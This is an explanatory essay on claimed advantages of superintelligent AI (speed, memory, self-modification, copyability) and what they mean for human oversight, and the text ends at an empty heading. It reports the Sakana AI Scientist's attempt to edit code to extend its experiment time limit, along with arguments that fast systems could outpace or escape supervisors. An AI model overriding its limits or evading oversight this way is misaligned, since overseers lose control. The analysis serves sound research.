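# Speed, memory, lifespan and self-modification in superintelligent AI, and what they mean for human control

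## What is claimed about superintelligent machines, and what control requires

Superintelligence is the usual name for an AI system that would far exceed human ability, including the ability of large groups of experts, across virtually all tasks. No such system exists. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about what one would be like and whether people could keep it under control, and much of the argument rests on four claims about digital machines:

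- A superintelligent machine would think thousands or even millions of times faster than a person.
- It would remember without practical limit, and its copies could share whatever any one of them had learned.
- It could change its own code or design its own successors, and so make itself more capable.
- It would have no built-in lifespan, because anyone with the files could copy it and restart it on new hardware.

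How far a system must exceed human ability to count as superintelligent is partly a matter of choice. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a high bar. A system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they cannot build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. The system must also finish sooner than the experts, "say by a factor of 10 or more". AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, does not qualify because it was superhuman only at Go.

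This characterisation therefore makes some speed advantage true by definition, since a superintelligence must do a research field's decade of work in about a year. That roughly tenfold advantage is modest next to factors of thousands or millions, and it applies to finished work rather than the pace of a single line of thought. Genewein and colleagues allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances (separate running copies), so it could finish within the year just by dividing up the work.

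### Where the claims come from

The earliest of these claims was about self-modification. The British mathematician Irving John Good, whose remarks appear in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity would design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He also expected computer pulses to be perhaps a million times as fast as the brain's, but thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too, doing a great many things at once.

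*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) puts a version of the intelligence explosion into equations. In them, c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial combined, with the initial human community counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, and yearly spending on artificial researchers is R. Then dc/dt = Rx, because money buys researchers, and d(ln x)/dt = Ac, because researchers make computing cheaper. Solomonoff set the constant A so that the human community alone would double x every four years. The equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, so the community's growth rate rises with the square of its size, and c reaches infinity in a finite time. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, this takes about 11 years.

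Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. Such results usually mean that the equations have stopped holding, and the doubtful premise here was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. He instead estimated hundredfold growth over the 11 years. The essay also makes an early version of the memory claim, that training the first intelligent machine would cost a great deal but training the next would cost very little, because the contents of memory can be copied quickly between machines.

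The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that a machine's speed would make it hard to confine. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could think for a year in about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would talk his way out. Good had made the benefits of his machine conditional on its being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and Vinge thought this condition was the weak point.

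Vinge called mere acceleration "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the important kind. He argued that a dog's mind running at very high speed would not reach a human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. He also argued that an immortal mind would have to keep growing, because a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. On this view, a useful unlimited lifespan depends on memory and self-modification, not on hardware alone.

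Sotala (2012) surveyed the claims in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. He noted that small differences add up, since a mind only 10% faster than its rival gains more than an extra month each year. According to Sotala, faster thought needs hardware to keep improving, copying needs enough machines to run the copies, and nearly all the other advantages need minds that are easy to modify. He left open how far any of these advantages could be realised.

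Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the book's list of ten advantages, which includes all four claims. The first is speed, with microprocessors pulsing seven orders of magnitude faster than neurons. On shared memory, Bostrom wrote that a billion copies of a program might synchronise every hour, so that each knew what any of them had just learned. He added that this requires a common format for memories, which not every pair of machines would have.

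All five authors wrote before large language models existed. They argued from the general properties of computers and had no relevant working system to measure.

### Three readings of each claim

The sentence "a machine could think ten thousand times faster than a person" can mean that physics permits such a machine, that it could run on hardware at a price somebody would pay, or that existing systems already think that fast.

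Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, intend their claim about machine speed as a statement about physics. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of their If Anyone Builds It online supplement, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. Even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor steps in a row, the transistors would still do it 10,000 times faster. They say the thousand-step figure is not a prediction of how many operations a faithful simulation of a neuron would need.

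Physics allows computers far more powerful than any that people can buy. Sotala cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could perform at most 10⁴⁰ operations a second, while the highest estimate Sotala gives for emulating a brain in real time is 10²⁵. The computing power people can buy depends on the prices of chips, memory and electricity, which do not always fall. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the fast memory beside AI processors cost 35% more per gigabyte in 2025 than in 2023.

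Genewein and colleagues observe that today's models have memorised large parts of the internet. But they list handling very long texts and continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after deployment, among the models' clear weaknesses. Solomonoff predicted machines that would improve themselves, but reported that the programs of his day had failed to do so. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's Eurisko had not found good rules of thumb for itself.

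Many disputes about superintelligence arise because people use different readings of the same claim. One person says that a mind 10,000 times faster than ours is possible, another answers that no model runs that fast, and both are right. The switching rate of a transistor is poor evidence of what a data centre can sell at a profit, and a chatbot's slowness does just as little to show that physics rules out a faster mind.

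### How a language model produces text, and two kinds of speed

Large language models underlie today's leading AI systems, so assessing the speed claim starts with how they work. A model handles text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that hold what it has learned. To produce one token, the computer passes a numerical form of the text so far through a stack of layers, which run in order because each needs the previous layer's result. Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, has 80 layers. The last layer yields one new token, which the computer adds to the text before starting the next pass.

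A model writes one token at a time, so token 500 has to wait for token 499. Ma and Patterson explain that only the writing is sequential, and that the computer processes all the tokens of an input at the same time. A model can therefore take in several books in seconds and then need far longer to write out a long chain of reasoning.

Fetching the weights is usually the slowest part of each pass, because the processor has to read them from memory again for every token. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, where generating one token requires reading 140 gigabytes of weights and less than 1.4 gigabytes of everything else. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the processor uses each weight only once per read, and that its arithmetic units sit idle while it waits for more weights.

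A rough ceiling follows. By Ma and Patterson's figures, a 2026 processor with eight stacks of the newest memory can read about 16.4 terabytes a second. It needs some 8.5 milliseconds to get through 140 gigabytes, so it cannot write more than about 117 tokens a second for one user. (Models that call on only some of their weights for each token have less to read.)

Spreading a model's weights over several chips makes it faster because each chip reads only its share, but the chips must exchange results several times in every layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts four exchanges per layer when the number of chips is large, which makes 320 waits per token for a model with 80 layers. Each wait grows longer as chips are added, so beyond a certain number, adding another chip makes the model slower, whatever the buyer's budget.

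All of this concerns serial speed, meaning how fast a system completes steps that must follow one another. Throughput is the total work it does per second, including work done in parallel. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, illustrates the difference with a search for a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person would, although together they could answer ten different questions in the time one person takes to answer one.

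Language models achieve high throughput because one reading of the weights can serve many users at once. If the processor above handles 100 short requests together, it writes up to 11,700 tokens a second, and each user still receives 117. Erdil shows that extra requests add no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. The gain in throughput is smaller with long texts, because the chip must also store and read separate intermediate results for each conversation.

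Higher throughput can substitute for serial speed only where a job can be split into parts that run in parallel. Sotala gives the standard formula, Amdahl's law: if a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). If nine tenths of the job can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it just under ten times faster, because the remaining tenth still runs at the original speed.

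### What control requires

An off switch is only a small part of controlling an AI system. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) divide human oversight into four parts. They developed the scheme for today's AI agents, which turn a user's goal into a plan and carry it out with software tools. They draw on fieldwork in a biology laboratory.

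Knowledge means understanding what the system can do, and where and how it fails. Observation means seeing and being able to interpret what it does, including the intermediate steps. Control means directing it by limiting its tools and data, forbidding some actions and requiring permission for others. Timely intervention means pausing, correcting, reversing or shutting down its work before errors compound. Intervention depends on the other three because, as Passi and Singh put it, a pause button is no help to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

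The four claimed properties make different parts of this scheme harder. Serial speed makes it harder to intervene in time. Even at the tenfold advantage Google DeepMind describes, a system that ran while its supervisor slept for eight hours would do 80 hours of work, or two ordinary working weeks. High throughput is more of a problem for observation, because a hundred thousand instances can produce far more than anyone could read, even if none of them is fast.

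Memory mainly threatens human control by making what people know about the system out of date. Pre-release tests describe the system as it was when tested, so their results become less accurate as it keeps learning. If copies of the system share what they learn, the results become less accurate for all of them.

Self-modification undermines knowledge in the same way, but it is a greater danger to control, because a system that can rewrite a software limit is not bound by it. Passi and Singh give a small example from 2024, when the company Sakana AI tested an agent called the AI Scientist that ran its own experiments under a time limit. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The agent was changing an experiment's code, not its own, but the developers had left the time limit in code that the agent could edit.

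An unlimited lifespan makes shutdown less effective as a last resort, because switching off one instance achieves little if copies exist elsewhere. The same durability also helps supervisors, who can halt a digital system for as long as they like, keep a backup and restore an earlier version. Whether it does more to help or hinder human control depends largely on who holds the copies.

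## The case that such a system would outpace any human supervisor

The best-known argument that people could not supervise a superintelligence starts from the fact that a computer's components switch and exchange signals millions of times faster than a brain's. If even a small share of that advantage carried over to thinking, a machine could do years of thinking while its supervisor read a report, and spend some of those years designing faster hardware for itself. Bostrom and Sotala develop parts of this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares gave it its bleakest form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's thesis is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

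### Brains and computers compared

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. The microprocessors Bostrom considered in 2014 ran at about 2 gigahertz, or two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he concludes that anything a person does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in a row, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. This works well for recognising patterns but badly for long calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, and Bostrom points out that many of the most useful algorithms are hard to split into parallel parts. A machine that combined brain-like pattern matching with fast sequential processing could therefore do many mental tasks far more efficiently than a person.

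Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 120 metres a second, and light travels 2.5 million times faster. Bostrom used this difference to compare how large biological and electronic minds could be. If any two parts of a mind must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain could be no larger than a sphere 60 centimetres across, the distance a nerve signal covers in 5 milliseconds. That sphere has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. Under the same limit, an electronic system could fill 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the volume of a dwarf planet.

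No machine could take full advantage of both size and speed. During a signal's 10-millisecond round trip, a 2-gigahertz processor goes through 20 million cycles, so the far ends of a planet-sized mind would do most of their computing without input from each other. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) that very fast computation has to be small, because light travels only about a foot in a nanosecond. For speed of thought, the relevant comparison is with a machine no bigger than a brain, which signals could cross about 2.5 million times faster than nerve signals do.

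Skull size and the body's energy supply also limit the human brain, which has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons. A computer can fill a warehouse and connect by cable to more machines. People can hold four or five items in working memory. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult remembers about a billion bits in total, roughly a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone could store when he was writing. He warned against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's, but he expected machines to have more of it, which might let them grasp at once relationships that people have to work through piece by piece.

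The remaining hardware advantages Bostrom lists are reliability and lifespan. Transistors make fewer errors than neurons, so a machine needs less duplication to guard against them. Brains tire after a few hours and start to decay permanently after a few decades, and Bostrom notes that microprocessors have neither problem. These limits matter more the faster a mind runs. At 10,000 times human speed, a century of thinking takes less than four days, so an exact copy of a human brain, ageing included, would wear out within a week. Sotala describes a remedy for tiredness, which is to save a copy of the mind while it is rested and return to that copy whenever the running one tires.

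Bostrom conceded in 2014 that only the leading supercomputers came within the range of plausible estimates of the brain's total computing power. He based his case on how far hardware could still improve. Sandberg writes that a computer made of ordinary molecules would begin to break its own chemical bonds above about 10¹⁵ switches a second. He estimates that the computers of 2018 were about five orders of magnitude short of that limit.

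### The 10,000-fold estimate

Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000 starts from the same ten-million-fold ratio as Bostrom's, in slightly rounder numbers, and gives up a factor of 1,000 for the work of a single neural spike:

10⁹ operations per second ÷ (100 spikes per second × 1,000 operations per spike) = 10,000

The figure of 1,000 is a number of sequential steps, not transistors. If imitating a spike took a million transistors that all switched at the same moment, the machine would need many transistors but would take only one step. The complexity of neurons therefore weakens the estimate only where one part of the work has to wait for another.

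The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* explains why it considers 1,000 steps generous. It starts with a crude model in which each neuron is either firing or silent, and fixed circuits work out which neurons will fire next. Such a device would run at the speed of its transistors, but it would probably not do what a brain does, because real spikes differ in strength and in how quickly they rise and fade, and because fixed circuits cannot learn. The supplement therefore supposes that hundreds of transistors record the strength of each spike and must change state 1,000 times as it travels, with each change depending on the last. By this estimate, the machine would still be 10,000 times faster than a person.

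Those 1,000 steps cover only the passing on of a spike. A machine would also have to compute whether the neuron fires, which depends on the signals reaching it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists do not agree on how many transistors this would take. They would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 steps in series, because biological computation tends to be far more parallel than serial. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it could be far off and the machine would still be faster. If each spike took 100,000 steps in series, the machine would be 100 times faster than a person, and the advantage would disappear only at ten million steps.

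Yudkowsky and Soares say that physics permits minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours, "if not millions or billions", and they treat existing transistors as only a lower bound on what is possible. Their estimate illustrates what physics allows and does not predict what simulating a neuron would take, so it leaves open what software such a mind would run.

### A world that barely moves

Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a human brain, accurate enough to think as the original did) running on fast hardware. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes Bostrom's description of what such an emulation could do. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million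 times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is about right, since a four-hour afternoon at the lower speed contains more than four and a half years of uninterrupted thought.

To such a mind the outside world would seem almost still. Bostrom imagines it watching a friend drop a teacup. The cup drifts towards the carpet for several hours while the friend's face slowly takes on a look of dismay, and the fast mind has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (He exaggerates a little. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter.)

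A mind this fast would find ordinary objects very slow to work with. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's suggestion that it might cope partly by being very small, since small things can move quickly, or by living in a virtual environment. The virtual environment matters for supervision because a system that can test its plans in software does not have to wait for the physical world to find out whether they will work, although it still depends on the simulation being accurate.

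### From speed to loss of control

Suppose a supervisor needs one minute to read a warning and press a button. A system that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human would have the equivalent of nearly a week to think in that minute. It could plan a course of action, test it in simulation, find the flaw and revise the plan several times before the supervisor's first response took effect. The supervisor's second response would be out of date because the situation would already have changed.

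Sandberg describes the problem in terms of control theory. A controller, such as a thermostat or a helmsman, observes what is happening and corrects it. Any delay means correcting from old information, so a slow helmsman oversteers and the boat sways from side to side. If the thing under control changes faster still, the controller can lose track of it altogether and become "worse than useless". Sandberg calls such a difference in speed between a process and its controller a "cybernetic gap". He compares it to an empire that cannot hold a distant province because rebels there can raise an army and dig in before troops arrive from the capital.

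A fast system can outpace its supervisors without being hostile or even clever. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur war of 40 years earlier, and oil prices jumped. Sandberg uses the case to show that automated traders can misread the news. When the rewards go to whoever reacts first, checking a report takes too long, and once prices have begun to move, acting only on what is true is no longer profitable. The episode involved simple programs in a single market, so it is modest evidence about superintelligence, but it does show that a person can understand a system perfectly well and still be too slow to correct it.

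Bostrom, as summarised by Sandberg, compared the speed of possible transitions to superintelligence with the time people need to make decisions. In a slow transition, a society has time to debate and respond. In a medium one, it has no time for deep thought and may have to rely on measures it prepared in advance. In a fast one, events move too quickly for human decisions to matter. If a system runs thousands of times faster than its supervisors, they therefore have to do most of the useful supervision before it is switched on.

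Yudkowsky and Soares add that a system need not be better than people at everything. They think a strong advantage in one or two respects might be decisive, and they cite the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated other societies without having different brains. They argue that small advantages in science, technology and planning compound quickly, and that a machine's advantages would not be small. The conquest is an imperfect parallel for an advantage in speed, since the Spaniards thought no faster than their opponents, but it supports the narrower claim that one group can dominate another without being more intelligent.

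Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition would wear away a requirement that the system wait for human approval before it acts. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) illustrates this with a story, labelled speculative, in which companies check their systems' work carefully at first. After months or years without a serious mistake, they drop the checks to save time, and companies that keep them fall behind. The systems then develop their own successors, modifying them hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so that several generations pass within minutes. Those least bound by their original programmers improve fastest and drift furthest from what the programmers intended. Sandberg sees a milder form of the same pressure in drone warfare, where faster machines make the human pilot the slowest part of the system, and the pilot takes the blame for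 poor performance.

### The speed explosion

A digital mind might be much faster than people from its first day. Sotala describes how a "hardware overhang" could cause this. If software develops more slowly than hardware, the computers available when somebody first writes a program that can think may be far more powerful than the program needs. Alternatively, machines that start at human speed might make themselves faster, which is the idea behind the speed explosion.

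Suppose that machine researchers begin at human speed and need two years of thought to design hardware that doubles their speed. The next doubling also takes two years of thought, but the researchers now think twice as fast, so only one calendar year goes by. The third takes six months and the fourth takes three. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

After n doublings, the researchers think 2ⁿ times faster than people, and 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. The tenth doubling, which makes them about 1,000 times faster than people, comes a day and a half before the end of the fourth year. In theory, infinitely many more doublings follow in the remaining time.

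In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers credits the argument to Solomonoff, although Solomonoff's equations describe a growing community of machine researchers rather than researchers who each think faster. The four-year series comes from Yudkowsky, who set it out in 1996. Chalmers stresses that a speed explosion is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, though the two can happen together. If every generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within the same four years. Chalmers did not expect this to happen literally, because a universe with finite energy limits both. But he thought human brains were unlikely to be anywhere near the limit, so the argument still gave some reason to expect machines far beyond human capacity in a relatively short time.

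As soon as Yudkowsky posted the series to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson raised two objections in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Hanson, 1996). He replied that computing power is not the same as intelligence, and that Yudkowsky had given no good reason why computing power should double every two years *of the researchers' own time*. Computing power had doubled at regular intervals in an industry staffed by people, but it did not follow that the industry would go ten times faster if its engineers thought ten times faster.

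Yudkowsky later accepted that the series was not a realistic scenario. In a 1998 post, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, he wrote that nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever, or that machines would have exactly the same abilities as human engineers. He had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback. Once technology can improve the minds that produce technology, the rate of progress depends on how much progress there has already been, and the history of human progress stops being a good guide to what comes next. He did not expect the real process to be gentler, because the series left out gains in intelligence and new technologies such as molecular manufacturing.

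The series also leaves out the time it takes to build anything. Researchers who think faster can finish a design sooner, but somebody still has to make the chips, and Sotala names the physical construction of computers as a point where the acceleration might stall. Suppose that every generation needs a fixed manufacturing time of m years on top of the design work. The total time for n doublings becomes

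4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + nm years

The first part still never exceeds four. The second part grows by m with every generation, without limit, so the sum no longer converges and the infinity disappears, however small m is. The table gives the totals for a manufacturing time of six months, chosen only for illustration.

| Doublings | Speed relative to people | Years, design time only | Years, with six months of manufacturing per generation |
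|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.00 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.50 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.88 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.00 | 9.0 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 4.00 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4.00 | 14.0 |

The growth is still exponential and very fast. Human engineers with the same factories would need two and a half years for each doubling and 25 years for ten. The machine researchers need nine years for ten, with the later doublings coming almost every six months. However fast they think, they can never do better than one doubling every six months, which is five times the human rate. Amdahl's law applies again here, because manufacturing does not speed up.

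A defender of the speed explosion can reply that faster researchers would improve the factories too. If manufacturing started at six months and became 10% shorter with each generation, total manufacturing time would be five years, and the whole process would reach infinity after nine. The outcome depends on whether manufacturing time keeps shrinking by some minimum proportion or settles at a floor. There must be a floor, since no physical process takes zero time, but a floor of minutes rather than months would be little help to a supervisor.

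A thought experiment in *Sustained Strong Recursion* shows why ordinary experience with computers is a poor guide to the speed explosion. *Sustained Strong Recursion* supposes that Intel's engineers had to design their next chips on computers from 1998, and guesses that their progress would stay well above the 1998 rate because the work depends on more than computers. In the speed explosion, by contrast, the engineers themselves run on the new chips. Nobody has observed such an industry, so the size of the effect is a matter of argument.

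Sotala regards a jump to superintelligence within weeks or hours as a "conservative guess" for safety planning, because it leaves people the least time to prepare. He also thinks such scenarios may have received too much attention. Machines that improved over years or decades could also be dangerous, particularly if they stayed fairly weak for a long time before a breakthrough made them much more powerful.

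### What the argument depends on

The argument works only if the speed of components carries over to the speed of thought. Bostrom's ratio and the 10,000-fold estimate both compare switching rates, and critics object that a chip's switching rate is a poor guide to how fast the system running on it can reason.

The argument also assumes that the speed of thought is what limits the system's progress. *Superintelligence 6* reports the technology writer Kevin Kelly's view that faster thought would not speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon become the bottleneck. Supporters of the argument recognise this possible limit. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* lists among its topics whether, and how much, the tools for sensing and manipulating the world would hold back a faster thinker.

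Finally, the supervisors have to stay at human speed. Sandberg notes that if a process and its controller speed up together, nothing changes. People could try to keep pace by using equally fast machines as supervisors, but they would then have to rely on machines whose work they could not follow in real time either.

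## The case that the advantages are real but limited by cost and the physical world

Even if machines think much faster than people, the world may not change at the same rate, because thinking is only part of most work. Cells take days to grow and clinical trials take years, and a faster thinker still has to wait for the results. On this view, the digital advantages are real and large, but their effect depends on how much of a job is thinking and how much computing power someone will pay for.

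### Ten to a hundred times human speed

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, expects very capable AI soon but thinks its advantages will be limited. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei adds that the physical world, or other software the system has to use, may respond too slowly for it to keep up that pace.

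Amodei's range is based on how fast language models work rather than how fast their components switch. Models in 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. An ordinary reader needs about two minutes for a 500-word page and an ordinary typist about twelve, so the models were some 60 times faster at reading and 36 times faster at writing. Amodei noted that larger models run more slowly and better chips run faster, and that these effects had so far roughly cancelled out. The 10,000-fold estimate, which concerned what physics allows, is 100 to 1,000 times higher than his figures.

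Amodei (2026) repeats the range in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He also writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", which is above his range, and then imagines a country of them taking ten cognitive actions for each of ours, which is at its lower end. The range is therefore best read as a rough order of magnitude.

### Where extra intelligence stops helping

Amodei rejects both the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little because data and social factors already set the pace. He uses the economic concept of marginal returns to work out what would happen between these extremes. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a project that is short of something else may likewise gain little from more intelligence. He suggests five things that could run short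 or get in the way.

One limit is the speed of the outside world. Experiments on cells and animals take time, which may be impossible to shorten, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next. Amodei says hardware, materials science and anything that involves communicating with people are limited in the same way.

A lack of data can also limit what intelligence achieves. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

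Some systems are too complex to predict, however good the predictor. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Measuring them a million times more precisely extends it by about twenty.

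Amodei's fourth limit is human institutions: the legal requirements on clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits, and the behaviour of governments. He thinks regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work. His last limit is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

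Amodei then applies these limits to biology, a field he has worked in. He guesses that powerful AI would make progress at least ten times faster, so that 50 to 100 years of it would take 5 to 10, though this is only one informed person's guess. In his account, more than half of progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and more talented researchers could make such discoveries sooner. The gene-editing method CRISPR is a good example of a discovery delayed by the lack of an idea rather than an experiment. It came from a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

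He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. A thousand years in ten is the same hundredfold rate as a hundred in one, but a single year leaves time for only a few rounds of experiment, and researchers can learn some things only by trying, failing and trying again.

Suppose a research programme needs ten rounds, each with nine months of thought and three months in the laboratory, so it takes ten years. If thought became instantaneous, it would take two and a half years. To go faster, the researchers would have to shorten the experiments or do fewer rounds. If they tested many ideas at once and so needed only four rounds, they would finish in a year. Amodei expects a lot of this parallel work, but it requires more laboratory space and equipment as well as more thought.

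### What grows with computing power, and what does not

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind list six advantages of digital intelligence that increase as computers improve.

| Advantage | What more or better hardware adds |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Faster reading and faster action, if suitable sensors and machinery are attached |
| Internal processing speed | More steps in sequence or more work in parallel, possibly with diminishing returns |
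| Working memory and memorisation | More material in use at once and more facts stored |
| Independence from any one machine | Moves to faster or more efficient computers, or a spread over several |
| Lossless copying | More exact copies, including everything the original has experienced |
| Sharing of experience | Copies that learn from one another's records, or pool what they learn directly |

They expect the gap between people and machines to widen, because faster computers help AI systems much more than they help people. A second list gives the limits that even a superintelligence would face, and three of these matter most for the speed argument.

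An AI system must wait for physical experiments to run unless it can simulate them precisely enough. Genewein and colleagues call this constraint the "Embodied Bottleneck" and say that precise simulation may be impossible for the weather, living organisms, economies and societies. A system might propose a new biological mechanism within seconds and then need months of laboratory work to find out whether it was right. It is an open question whether superintelligence requires new concepts drawn from raw observation as well as from human writing. If it does, this bottleneck could limit the growth of machine intelligence to the pace of experimental science.

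Manipulating matter is also slow. Some logically possible arrangements of matter would need more space or energy than anyone has, and the rest still take time and materials to build. This limit keeps the speed explosion from becoming infinite.

Finally, any system has incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements, which limit what it can predict and control. A century of thought about a patient will not reveal a blood count that nobody has measured, although it may show which test to order. A system that wanted to outwit its supervisors would face the same limit, because it would have to guess much of what they knew and intended.

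The other limits on the list are fundamental physics, the difficulty of some computations, and logic, which makes some questions undecidable for any computer. Genewein and colleagues warn that we can infer little from these limits about what a superintelligence could do in practice. For example, no computer could search through every possible game of chess, but a program can play extremely well without playing perfectly.

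### Cost as a temporary limit

Unlike these limits, cost falls over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient software together cut the cost of a given AI job at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Well before 2036, a small company might be able to afford an advantage that only a government could afford this year.

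This extrapolation holds for a fixed job. More advanced systems may need far more computing power than current ones, and rivals may use up the savings by running more systems. Genewein and colleagues give the example of cyber-defence, where cheaper AI encourages both attackers and defenders to use more of it. The total supply of computing power depends on investment, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, and on finding enough energy, chips and sites for data centres. If investment slowed, each instance could still become cheaper, but there would be fewer instances than the trend implies.

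Work that needs no laboratory can also be expensive. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that an AI result in a theoretical field can require a lot of capital, so somebody has to decide how much each open problem is worth.

### How much a slow remainder matters

Amdahl's law, the formula for dividing a job among processors, also applies when one part of a job simply becomes faster. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

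1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on thinking and 10 on laboratory work. If thinking becomes 10,000 times faster, the 90 days shrink to 13 minutes, but the laboratory work still takes 10 days. The whole project is then about 10 times faster (1/(0.1 + 0.00009)). Infinitely fast thinking would raise this only to exactly 10, the limit given by 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the project spent thinking (here 0.9). The table gives the overall speed-up for other cases.

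| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

If a project is 90% thinking, using the 10,000-fold estimate instead of Amodei's upper figure raises its overall speed by less than a tenth. The disagreement about how fast machines could think therefore matters little for laboratory science but a great deal for work that is almost all thought. The maximum speed-up is 10-fold when thinking makes up 90% of the work and 100-fold when it makes up 99%, and purely digital work has no such maximum.

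*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that research will speed up first in formal and theoretical subjects. But few projects involve only thinking. A programmer has to wait for tests to run, and Genewein and colleagues note that even digital researchers would have to wait for simulations and computing experiments to finish.

Human approval can also be the slow part. Suppose a software project takes 99 days of thinking and one day of human review. If a machine does the thinking 10,000 times faster, that part takes 14 minutes, and the review takes up 99% of the total time. Anyone who wants the project done much sooner can then only shorten the review.

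The calculation also assumes a single project of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents and contrasts it with Gustafson's law, under which extra agents may not finish a given job much sooner but can do more jobs in the same time. If the number of projects has no similar limit, supervisors may still have much more work to oversee, even if each project speeds up only modestly.

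### Human and organisational change

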